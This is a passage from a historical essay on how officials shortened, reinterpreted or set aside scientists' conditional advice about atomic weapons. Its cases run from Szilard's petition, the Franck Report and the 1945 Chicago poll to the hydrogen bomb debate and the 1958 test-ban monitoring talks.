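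Wellerstein supports this with the drafts of Truman's August 9 radio speech, which Truman began work on during the voyage home from Europe and helped revise. The second draft, which Wellerstein dates to soon after the bombing, called Hiroshima "purely a military base" and said that the government had not wanted to kill "women and children and innocent civilians". On the morning of August 8, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the destroyed city. In the speech he delivered the next day, Truman no longer said "purely", and he claimed only to have wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". On August 10 he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing, and that he didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids".

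Truman may also not have expected a second attack so soon. The telegram Stimson showed him on July 24 gave August 6 as the approximate date for the first bomb "of tested type" and August 24 for the next. The project had tested only its plutonium design. It also had a uranium bomb that would be ready at nearly the same time, but someone who didn't know about the two designs could easily have expected one attack in early August and then a pause. In Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein adds that he has found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the strike order. Stimson and Marshall approved it and might not have thought he needed to see it.

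Burr summarizes a different reading of Truman's diary by Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank, in which Truman either did not understand the power of the new weapons or had deceived himself about the targets. If he deceived himself, he had the relevant facts but avoided the conclusion.

There is some evidence for this. In the same diary entry, Truman wrote that the United States could not drop "this terrible bomb" on Kyoto or Tokyo, so he knew it threatened cities. On June 6, when Stimson brought Truman the Interim Committee's proposal to hit a war plant among workers' houses, Stimson had also told him of his doubts about killing civilians by area bombing.

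Truman may also have known exactly what Hiroshima was and written the entry for later readers. He did not usually keep a diary, and Wellerstein concedes that Truman may have kept this one as raw material for public statements. By August 9, at least, Truman's public words are poor evidence of what he believed, since he called Hiroshima "a military base" after seeing the photograph. A War Department memorandum circulated that day urged officials to keep describing bombed targets as military, because the new weapon had left the country morally vulnerable.

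The speech drafts are weaker evidence than they seem. The fifth draft still contained "purely" alongside a passage based on a letter of August 8, so the word may have survived for some time after Truman saw the photograph. Newspapers were by then reporting that the bomb had destroyed 60 percent of the city, so even a speechwriter who had known the truth all along would have had good reason to cut the word.

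Truman's remark to the cabinet is harder to explain as pretense, because he was speaking privately and had just given up an attack he could have ordered. He therefore seems more likely to have sincerely misunderstood than to have lied. But self-deception is difficult to rule out, because the evidence would look much the same whether a president avoided asking how many civilians lived in a target city or was never told.

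The President's advisers may have seen no need to check what he knew. Bernstein argues in *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Foreign Affairs, 1995) that using the bomb did not raise profound moral issues for policymakers before Hiroshima. Stimson was a partial exception because he worried about Kyoto and area bombing, but he never proposed giving up the atomic attack.

### How Stimson protected Kyoto

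Kyoto had been the Target Committee's first choice in May. It had more than a million residents and several war factories. It was also an intellectual center, and the committee thought its people would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance.

In *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*, Wellerstein (2023) describes Stimson's "unprecedented and extraordinary efforts" to protect Kyoto. On May 30, Stimson told Groves that he did not want the city bombed. On June 1, he told General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, that it was the one city they must not bomb without his permission. Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind. At Potsdam, Stimson put his reasons to Truman again, and on July 24 Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis".

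Stimson had several advantages over the scientists. Groves answered to him, and he could raise the matter with Truman as often as he liked. He also approved the strike order, so he could check whether it respected his restriction. That restriction left much less room for argument than Szilard's condition, because anyone could tell whether Kyoto was on the target list.

Truman may have misunderstood the reasons for sparing Kyoto when he agreed to it. Stimson recorded in his diary the strategic argument that destroying Kyoto could embitter the Japanese and push them toward the Soviet Union after the war. Truman wrote about women and children. The restriction held anyway because Groves and the air force only had to leave one city alone, whatever Truman thought the reason was.

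Planners added Nagasaki to the target list in late July, and sparing Kyoto did not reduce the number of atomic bombs dropped. Agreeing to spare Kyoto may even have made Truman less likely to question the other targets, if Wellerstein is right that Truman thought he had just ruled out an attack on civilians.

### Whether delivery would have changed the outcome

The petition could have reached Truman in time. Groves dated his report on the New Mexico test July 18, and a courier got it to Stimson in Potsdam on July 21, as Wellerstein describes. Stimson took it straight to the President. If Compton had sent Szilard's envelope as urgently on July 19, Truman could have read it before the strike order and the Potsdam Declaration.

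The petition probably would not have stopped the bombing even if it had reached Truman. If Norris is right that Truman only left existing plans alone, the petition would have had to make him intervene in a project that was running without him. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* quotes the book's description of a project that "did not seek nor require his input". Bernstein likewise thinks the petition could not have halted the project's momentum. Gest agrees, although he calls it lamentable that the petition never got through.

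If Truman had read Szilard's condition, he could also easily have concluded that he was already meeting it, because he was about to publish surrender terms.

Truman had also already heard a warning about the future like the petition's. In April, Stimson had told him that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" if the weapon spread without control. The warning might have carried more weight coming from 70 scientists, but Stimson's had not led Truman to question the plans.

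After the war, Truman told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, but he tended to exaggerate his part in events. In a speech written in December 1945, he called the bombing "the most terrible decision" a man ever had to make. Unredacted points out that he was claiming more responsibility than the evidence supports, since on the basic question he had only agreed with Stimson, Groves and others.

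If Truman really believed that the target was purely military, the fact most likely to move him was that Hiroshima was a city. The first draft of Szilard's petition might have alerted him, because it referred to "the destruction of Japanese cities" and described atomic bombs as primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities". Szilard cut both phrases from the final version, which mentioned cities only as being in danger after the war. Truman could have read that version carefully and still believed that the target was purely military.

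Truman's order to stop the atomic bombing on August 10 suggests that he could respond to information about civilians, because he took control of the bomb within two days of seeing the photograph of Hiroshima. But Japan had just offered to surrender, and by August 14 he was ready to bomb again. If he had learned in July, before any such offer, that Hiroshima was full of civilians, he might have asked Stimson for a different target or a more explicit warning. He is much less likely to have called off the attack.

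## How the scientists' conditions changed meaning in 1945

Szilard's petition ended up in a file in Stimson's office. Other advice from the project's scientists got further that summer, but senior scientists and officials shortened it or answered a different question from the one it raised. This happened to the report by James Franck's group at the Met Lab, to a poll of Chicago scientists, and to the Scientific Panel's advice on telling the Soviet Union about the bomb, which shrank to a passing remark.

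### What the Franck Report asked for

Franck's committee had seven members, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

The committee predicted that the American nuclear monopoly would last only a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the United States could not corner the world's uranium. It expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of nuclear weapons. Rivals might then need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw even. The United States would be at a disadvantage in a nuclear war because its people and industry were concentrated in a few large urban areas. The only good protection the committee saw was an international agreement backed by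 inspections. It thought that how the United States first revealed the bomb could decide whether other countries trusted it enough to sign one.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, therefore made their advice depend on the prospects for an agreement:

- If international control looked achievable, the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. It could then use the bomb against Japan if it obtained "a sanction of the United Nations" and of public opinion at home, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate the target area.
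- If control looked unlikely, it should put off even the demonstration, so that rivals would start later and the American lead would grow.
- If research would lose public support without a demonstration, waiting might be a mistake. Leaks could start the race anyway while American work slowed, and continued secrecy could make other nations suspicious.

The committee did not recommend an early, unannounced attack under any of these forecasts. If an international agreement was possible, such an attack would destroy the trust that the agreement required. If not, every rival would learn from the attack that the bomb worked, five or six years before the United States could expect a substantial stockpile. Even an official who thought international control was a fantasy therefore had a reason, based on national advantage, to hold back.

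The committee also anticipated an objection Byrnes had raised with Szilard two weeks earlier, that Congress would want results from the money it had spent. It pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them. Polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan.

The report was weak as a conditional demand because it depended on a forecast about diplomacy that nobody could check, and the committee left the judgment to the country's "supreme political and military leadership". The condition on using the bomb was also looser in the summary, where the government no longer needed approval from the allies and the public, as it did in the body, and a demonstration would merely give it the chance to "take into account" opinion at home and abroad before deciding. A government can take opinion into account and then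 go against it, and a busy official was more likely to read the summary.

The committee ended by urging the government to treat the bomb's use "as a problem of long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

### How the question changed

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. Arthur Compton attached a covering note that criticized the committee for not mentioning "the probable net saving of many lives" from using the bomb, or that the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in the next war if nobody used the bomb in this one.

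Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, calls both of Compton's criticisms of the Franck report erroneous and suspects that he wanted to weaken the report's effect. She is right about the first, because Franck's committee had written that a loss of confidence abroad might outweigh "the saving of American lives" through a sudden attack, and that delay could save more American lives later. Compton's other criticism is stronger than she allows. The committee warned at length about future wars, but it never asked whether an explosion on an empty island would frighten the world as much as a destroyed city.

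Burr notes that Compton also urged Stimson to study the report, which would be odd if he wanted to bury it. But Compton assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the report and reply within a few days, so Stimson could reasonably have waited for the reply. Compton sat on the panel, so he helped answer a report he had already criticized. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the original. Rabinowitch later remembered a feeling that the scientists were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

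The panel replied to Franck's 16-page report with the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), written on June 16. The panel said that Stimson's side had asked it "to comment on the initial use of the new weapon", a request that presupposed the weapon would be used. It described a range of opinion among scientists, from a "purely technical demonstration" to the military attack most likely to bring surrender, and placed itself closer to the second. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," its members wrote, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

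Franck's committee wanted the allies to watch a demonstration, to preserve the chance of an agreement. The demonstration could have done that even if Japan had fought on. But the panel judged the proposal by whether it would end the war, which the committee had not claimed it would do.

The panel also left out the need for approval from the allies and the American public, and the advice to delay even a demonstration if control looked unlikely. An official who read only the panel's reply would have thought that the opponents of immediate use all wanted to outlaw atomic weapons, and would not have learned that they had an argument for readers who expected an arms race.

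Still, the panel had a serious case. Its members mentioned the fear that using the bomb would weaken the American position in later negotiations, but also reported that other colleagues believed military use would "improve the international prospects" because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. This answered Franck's argument about international consequences, though only in a sentence. The panel also recognized an obligation to save American lives in the ongoing war.

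The practical objections to a demonstration were strong as well. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, lists four raised when the Interim Committee discussed the idea on May 31: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane, they might move American prisoners into the area, and the first real attack would lose its shock. The worries about the plane and the prisoners don't apply to a test in an American desert, but the other two do.

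Thorfin Hogness, who directed the Met Lab's chemistry division, described further doubts in a 1945 article from the archive of the University of Chicago Magazine. He wrote that arranging for Japanese officials to attend a test would have taken so long that the war would have ended first. Some scientists also feared that a test would not convince Americans of the danger ahead.

The panel had good grounds for doubting that a demonstration would make Japan surrender, but much weaker grounds for concluding that there was no acceptable alternative to military use. The alternatives included a specific warning and clearer surrender terms, and physicists had no particular expertise in either.

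In their last paragraph, the panel's members admitted that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" in deciding how to use atomic energy, and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised. By "proprietary rights" they meant that making the weapon did not entitle them to control it. Franck's committee had also declined to "speak authoritatively" on policy, but its members felt that their knowledge obliged them to offer suggestions.

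If Stimson had taken the panel's disclaimer literally, he would have had to discount its opinion on military use along with Franck's. In practice, the disclaimer did not hurt the panel, whose members already agreed with the government. It did more damage to the scientists who objected, because they had little besides their special knowledge to make officials listen.

The panel may have been less united than its reply suggests. Byers notes that, by Compton's account, Lawrence was reluctant to agree and his colleagues had to persuade him. Later summaries have also made the panel sound more certain than it was. The panel wrote "We can propose no technical demonstration", which described what four physicists had been able to think of by mid-June. *The Manhattan Project* presents this as a conclusion that no such demonstration could persuade the Japanese to give up.

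On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation to use the bomb without warning. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, writes that neither the committee nor the panel seriously considered Franck's proposals for international control, which included rationing uranium ore and tracking every pound mined. Her judgment seems fair for the control scheme itself, although the panel did put international relations first in its advice.

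Stimson probably knew the gist of the Franck Report by June 26, when Harrison summarized its basic arguments for him, but the committee had settled its advice five days earlier. According to Burr, Harrison was reminding Stimson that some of the scientists objected to military use of the bomb. If Harrison put it that broadly, he turned an objection to an early surprise attack into an objection to any attack.

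Compton may have encouraged this misunderstanding. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) blames him for the myth that Franck's committee and Szilard's petitioners unconditionally opposed any atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report confirms that this was a myth, because the committee set out steps that could make an attack acceptable. It is less clear that Compton started the myth, because the committee wrote with such horror about "indiscriminate destruction" that Harrison could have formed the same impression on his own.

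The public first read the report in a censored version. Rabinowitch asked permission to publish it in January 1946, and Manhattan Project officials required changes before it appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the officials had cut the closing request to treat the bomb's use as long-range policy, and a sentence that made an international agreement "the paramount objective". In another line, blacked out in the original, the scientists appear to have written that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". Wellerstein sees no technical reason for these cuts and suspects a political one, since Congress was then debating who should control atomic energy. Readers in 1946 could still learn that the scientists had wanted a demonstration, but they could not read the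 plainest statements of its purpose.

### The Chicago poll

In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Met Lab's Chicago section, to find out what the scientists there thought. According to Ptak (2008), Daniels had about 250 scientists under him, of whom 150 answered. Daniels (1945) explained in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he had taken the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. The chiefs chose whom to ask, so the sample was not random, but about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled took part.

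| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
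| 4. Give a public experimental demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Options 1 to 3, which all allowed military use at some point, drew 131 votes, or 87 percent. Options 2 to 5, which all ruled out immediate full use, drew 127 votes, or 85 percent. The totals overlap because 108 people, or 72 percent, chose option 2 or 3. These voters accepted full use of the bomb on condition that Japan first saw what it could do and had another chance to surrender. Quoting only one of the totals leaves out either their condition or their consent.

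Nichols made the first mistake when he cited the poll to Groves as support for the existing plans, which included no demonstration. *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* makes the opposite mistake, claiming that over 80 percent of the scientists "favored a demonstration shot only", when only the 16 people who chose option 4 did.

Option 2 also had broader support than its 46 percent of the vote. If the options ran from most to least forceful and each voter preferred those closest to their own choice, option 2 would have beaten option 1 by 127 votes to 23, option 3 by 92 to 58, and each of the other two by at least as wide a margin. What the Chicago scientists wanted therefore depends largely on the meaning of option 2's "military demonstration in Japan", which Daniels did not define.

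The phrase could mean a strike on a real military target. Hogness recalled a proposal from the scientists' discussions to bomb a target that mattered to the Japanese war effort, which would show the weapon's power while killing "as few civilians as possible". Under this proposal, a second bomb might follow if Japan did not surrender.

A "military demonstration" could also mean an atomic attack on a city, followed by a pause. *The Manhattan Project* uses the term for the direct use of the bomb that the Scientific Panel favored. On that reading, the government could say that Hiroshima was the demonstration and that it had done what the largest group of voters wanted.

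The ballot makes this hard to believe. A voter who wanted the attack most likely to force a quick surrender could choose option 1, so option 2 presumably meant something milder. Option 2 also required a renewed chance to surrender before full use. The strike order did not provide for one, and the second bomb fell three days after the first. Hogness's proposal fits the wording of option 2 better. But he wrote it after Hiroshima and did not mention the poll, so some of the 69 may have had a harsher attack in mind.

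Compton had already endorsed direct military use as a member of the panel, so he was not a neutral interpreter of the poll's result. When he forwarded papers from the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, he wrote summaries that American Diplomacy describes as "highly-opinionated". The *Bulletin* printed the poll in 1948, and Compton published it again in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. By then it mattered more as evidence of whether scientists had approved of the bombing than as advice on how to carry it out.

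Daniels also seems to have misdated the vote. He dated it "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. Ptak places the vote before the New Mexico test of July 16, which suggests Thursday, July 12. If so, the voters did not yet know whether the bomb would work and had not seen the final version of Szilard's petition.

The ballot left out the Franck committee's main concern, since none of its options mentioned Russia, international control or approval by the allies. Someone who wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb and then ask the allies before using it would have had to choose between option 3, which led to full use if Japan refused to surrender, and option 4, which excluded all military use. The observers in option 3 were Japanese, whereas Franck's committee had wanted the allies to watch. Like the panel, whoever wrote the options treated the bomb's first appearance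 mainly as a question of how to obtain Japan's surrender.

### From an invitation to a passing remark

The Scientific Panel's reply of June 16 contained its own condition, stated before the endorsement of military use. Before using the weapons, the United States should tell Britain, Russia, France and China that it had made "considerable progress", that it might have atomic weapons ready during the war, and that it "would welcome suggestions" about how they could cooperate to make the weapon improve international relations. According to Burr, many of the scientists supported telling Stalin beforehand, whether or not they agreed with Franck about the bombing.

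The panel wanted to offer the Soviets information early to build trust, but Stimson and Truman were already treating it as something to trade. On June 6, they had discussed telling the Soviets only after a successful test, and agreed that any atomic partnership would depend on "quid pro quos" over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

The Quebec Agreement also created a legal complication, because it barred Britain and the United States from giving other countries information about the bomb without each other's consent, as the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* explains.

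The Interim Committee nevertheless moved toward the panel's position on June 21. At the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, it recommended that Truman tell Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It said Truman might also propose later talks to ensure that the weapon became "an aid to peace". The committee had still favored secrecy earlier that month, so this was a success for the scientists. But France and China would not be at the conference, and Truman was only given the option of mentioning future talks, whereas the panel had wanted to ask other countries for suggestions.

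Stimson made the announcement to Stalin conditional. At the July 4 meeting with the British, he said he had advised Truman "to watch the atmosphere" at Potsdam. Bundy and Makins recorded that if the Soviets proved frank on other questions, Truman might tell Stalin about the work and say that there would soon be an attempt to use a weapon. If the weapon succeeded, the powers would need to discuss how to handle it "in the interests of world peace". If Stalin pressed for more, Truman could decline for the time being.

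Stimson had a sensible reason for telling Stalin something, because relations among the allies could suffer if Truman said nothing at the conference and the United States used the bomb a few weeks later. But the panel had proposed openness as a way to improve relations, and Stimson wanted to see good relations first. He also left it to Truman to judge whether Stalin had been frank enough.

The successful test on July 16 changed the leaders' reasons for telling the Russians about the weapon. Stimson discussed this at Potsdam on July 22 with his aide Harvey Bundy, Churchill and Lord Cherwell. In a diary entry published by the State Department, he wrote that all four favored telling the Russians "at least that we were working on that subject" and meant to use the weapon once it was ready. Churchill no longer worried about giving the Russians this information and was inclined to use it "as an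 argument in our favor in the negotiations". The minimum they agreed on did not include an offer of talks.

Stimson was also losing faith in international control. After watching the Soviet delegation at Potsdam, he wrote to Truman that no control organization could work effectively if it relied on an autocratic state with a secret police. He advised going slowly. According to the Department of Energy, Truman and Byrnes apparently took his advice and decided to inform Stalin while revealing as little as possible.

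Truman spoke to Stalin on July 24, as the day's session broke up. There is no official record of what he said, but the State Department has collected four later accounts. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon "of unusual destructive force", and that Stalin was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, remembered much the same. Byrnes, who heard about the exchange from Truman on the drive back, added that Truman had told Stalin the United States would use the bomb very soon unless Japan surrendered. Churchill, who watched from about five yards away, asked Truman afterward how it had gone, and Truman replied that Stalin "never asked a question".

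None of these accounts has Truman calling the weapon atomic or suggesting that the allies discuss its future. He did not do what the panel had advised, though on a generous reading he met the Interim Committee's main recommendation, because he told Stalin about a new weapon before using it. The Department of Energy calls his remark "the minimum necessary" to warn the Soviets.

Stalin learned little from Truman's statement, since his spies had already told him about the project. A fuller statement would therefore have given away few secrets, and Truman mainly withheld the offer to cooperate. That offer might well have failed. Stimson's doubts about inspecting a police state were reasonable, and Stalin could have dismissed the invitation as a formality, since it would have come 13 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

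The panel had also made its condition easy to drop. Its members did not say what should happen if the government skipped the invitation, and in the next paragraph they wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Officials could quote that endorsement without meeting the condition.

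## Conditions that depend on what a rival does

At Potsdam, Stimson wanted Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb only if the Russians proved frank on other questions. Other conditions on a rival's conduct take the form "do not build this unless they do" or "stop testing for as long as they stop". For example, the 1992 American ban on underground tests would lapse if a foreign state tested. Some AI developers have written similar clauses about competitors into their safety policies.

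Scientists have good reason to propose such terms, because a government that refuses to give up a weapon outright may agree to do so if its enemy does the same. But the scientists then lose control over deciding whether the rival has met the condition, because evidence about its laboratories comes from spies, aircraft and seized papers, and officials decide who sees it. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, knew this, but most of its scientists did not, and the work continued.

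Officials also take the blame for falling behind. A minister who builds a weapon that the rival never wanted has wasted money, but he can say he was being careful. If he holds back and the rival gets the weapon first, he has no such excuse. He will therefore tend to treat doubt about the rival as a reason to go ahead.

### Two ways to refuse the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. Officials were still shocked, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) by Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories.

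Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Designers could make the explosion larger by adding deuterium, limited only by how much the aircraft or ship could carry. They expected the bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

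The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a statutory panel of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met on October 29 and 30, 1949. In their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they estimated a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, given a concerted effort, but none of the eight would endorse a high-priority program. They also recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, so they were not rejecting nuclear weapons in general.

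The members disagreed about how to refuse. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced", fearing that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Their refusal did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American program would not deter the Russians from building the weapon, and that if the Russians used it, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. They left one small opening, writing that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of such a weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes".

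The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to tell the world that it was wrong to start developing it. They thought he could at the same time invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons. They believed the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, and other countries would very probably detect the explosion. The United States, they reasoned, could then retaliate with its stock of atomic bombs.

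Fermi and Rabi did not write what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused, but others soon supplied an answer. Oppenheimer wrote in the covering report that some members wanted a commitment "conditional on the response of the Soviet government". Ten days later the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum on the advice, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). In it, he and his fellow commissioners wrote that two advisers would renounce the weapon "only upon condition that Soviet Russia gives its pledge".

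This was probably an accurate account of the policy the two men favored. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, presume that the two would have reluctantly supported development after a refusal. Fermi testified in 1954 that he would have tried to outlaw the weapon and, failing that, gone ahead with regret. But the summary left out their moral objection, which did not depend on anything Moscow did, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought their opposition was just a bargaining position.

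### From the advisers to Truman

The five commissioners were divided too. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, they thought he should proceed with the Super, provided the Defense Department agreed. Like Fermi and Rabi, they wanted the United States to ask first, but Dean doubted that the Soviets would agree and expected the weapon to be useful if they didn't.

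Smyth wanted new negotiations as well, and an early review of the decision if they failed. But he did not want to make the American position depend on "some specific act or statement by the Russians", or to negotiate under the threat of a Super. He pointed out that the government could reverse a decision to hold back more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

Strauss set a much looser test in his own letter to the President, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He thought it unwise for the United States to renounce on its own any weapon that an enemy "can reasonably be expected to possess". An American forecast that the Soviets would have the weapon would meet this test, even if they had neither refused a pledge nor built anything.

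On November 18 Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Later that month the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it.

The committee's staff never settled the Super's military value. Paul Fine, a Commission analyst, calculated that unless the new bombs were very large, they would destroy hardly more area than the atomic bombs the same materials and plants could have produced. He also asked whether there were enough targets for such large weapons. The Defense Department had full access to the Commission's technical information but, as Hewlett and Duncan report, gave the Commission almost no military estimates in return.

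When the three men met on December 22, Johnson said that his department could consider giving up the Super only if the Soviet Union accepted international control. Fermi and Rabi had proposed that the United States hold off on the weapon while it sought a pledge that needed no system of international control. Johnson's condition required an agreement that had been stalled in the United Nations for years, and he wanted to build the weapon in the meantime.

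The General Advisory Committee's report reached the White House, unlike Szilard's petition, but the committee had no chance to answer the case against it. The Joint Chiefs wrote a critique in January. Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer but was told that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told colleagues that the scientists had gone far beyond their competence by opposing the Super on moral and political grounds. Members of the 1945 Scientific Panel had suffered no consequences when they disclaimed political competence while supporting the government's plan.

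The advisers' opposition later hurt Oppenheimer. In December 1953, Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed a letter of charges against Oppenheimer that included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954.

Gordon Arneson, the former secretary of the Interim Committee, directed the State Department's study. He saw little reason to expect the Soviets to hold back, or to agree to an acceptable control plan if the United States appealed to them. He recommended that the Commission find out whether the Super could work and that Truman put off any decision on producing it in quantity.

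This was less of a compromise than it looked, because the advisers had already explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked. The United States would have to build the weapon to find out if it was feasible. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, had asked in December whether a country that developed the weapon could then avoid producing it. The special committee also recognized the difficulty, and the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the committee's question about whether a feasibility program "prejudges the more fundamental decisions".

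The three men took their recommendation to Truman on January 31, 1950. According to Oxford University Press, he had already made up his mind, asked "What the hell are we waiting for?" and ended the meeting after seven minutes. In another account, he asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, and his advisers said they could. Neither question was about whether the Soviets would agree not to build it. The United States never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, so their condition was never tested.

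In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had directed the Commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The United States would do this "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". This condition also depended on what the rival did, but it had the United States continue weapons work while it waited instead of holding off.

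| Who | What the United States would do first | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the advisers | Renounce the weapon | Nothing the Soviets did |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite a pledge | Presumably a Soviet refusal |
| Smyth | Hold back and reopen talks | A review if the talks failed |
| Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow in secret | Failure of the approach |
| Truman | Develop the weapon | A "satisfactory" control plan |

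If nobody made the first diplomatic move, the United States would remain without the weapon under Smyth's plan and would build it under Truman's. Truman's government would also judge whether a control plan was satisfactory. According to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

The scientists' advice slowed Truman's decision but did not constrain it. He had their report, and the issue took three months. Lilienthal reminded Acheson that if the Commission had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the larger questions. But Acheson thought that pressure for a decision had become too strong to allow more delay.

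### Limits on first use and the first test

On February 4, 1950, twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, asked the United States to declare that it would use the hydrogen bomb only if an enemy first used one against it or its allies. They accepted that the government might develop the bomb to prevent others from using it. Their condition was much easier to recognize than a secret research program, since nobody could overlook a hydrogen bomb attack.

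Truman made no such declaration, and the United States continued to reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. One reason was that the military relied on atomic weapons as its only means of defending Western Europe, as General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had acknowledged to Lilienthal in December. The physicists asked for a limit only on the hydrogen bomb, but a promise never to use it first would have cast doubt on the rest of that strategy.

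In 1952, Vannevar Bush and a State Department disarmament panel chaired by Oppenheimer made a second proposal. They wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and explore an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. Such an agreement would need few inspectors, because each country could detect a large explosion by the other. Bush also objected to holding the test just before a presidential election, since the next president would have to live with the consequences.

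The special committee rejected a long postponement. Truman would have welcomed a short delay past the election but did not order one. On November 1, local time, the United States exploded a device called Mike in the Marshall Islands. The explosion had the force of ten million tons of TNT.

By then the Defense Department had been pressing for more speed. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Acting Secretary Foster had asked the special committee to reconsider the scale of the effort because of "recent developments". Truman's 1950 decision had given the program staff and money, and the designers had since found a method that worked. Bush was therefore asking officials to stop shortly before they got their result, much as opponents of the atomic bomb had in July 1945.

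### The test moratorium

Mike and the tests that followed were visible to the whole world, and their fallout made a halt to testing popular. Governments still wanted to know whether a rival could cheat. In early 1958 a working group under Bethe studied how the United States might monitor a halt and what each side would lose. According to its report, published by the State Department, the group could not agree on whether a halt would bring a net military advantage or disadvantage. The group also warned that the effect on the weapons laboratories would depend partly on whether their staffs believed the halt was permanent.

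According to the National Academies, the President's Science Advisory Committee advised Dwight Eisenhower that a ban could be monitored and would serve American security. This went against the positions of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Only the claim about monitoring was technical, and the Americans could examine it together with the Soviets.

Specialists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, at what became known as the Conference of Experts. They examined four ways to detect a nuclear explosion: collecting radioactive debris from the air, and recording sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They disagreed over how well anyone could tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the National Security Archive notes that they still produced a report, which proposed a network of 170 control posts.

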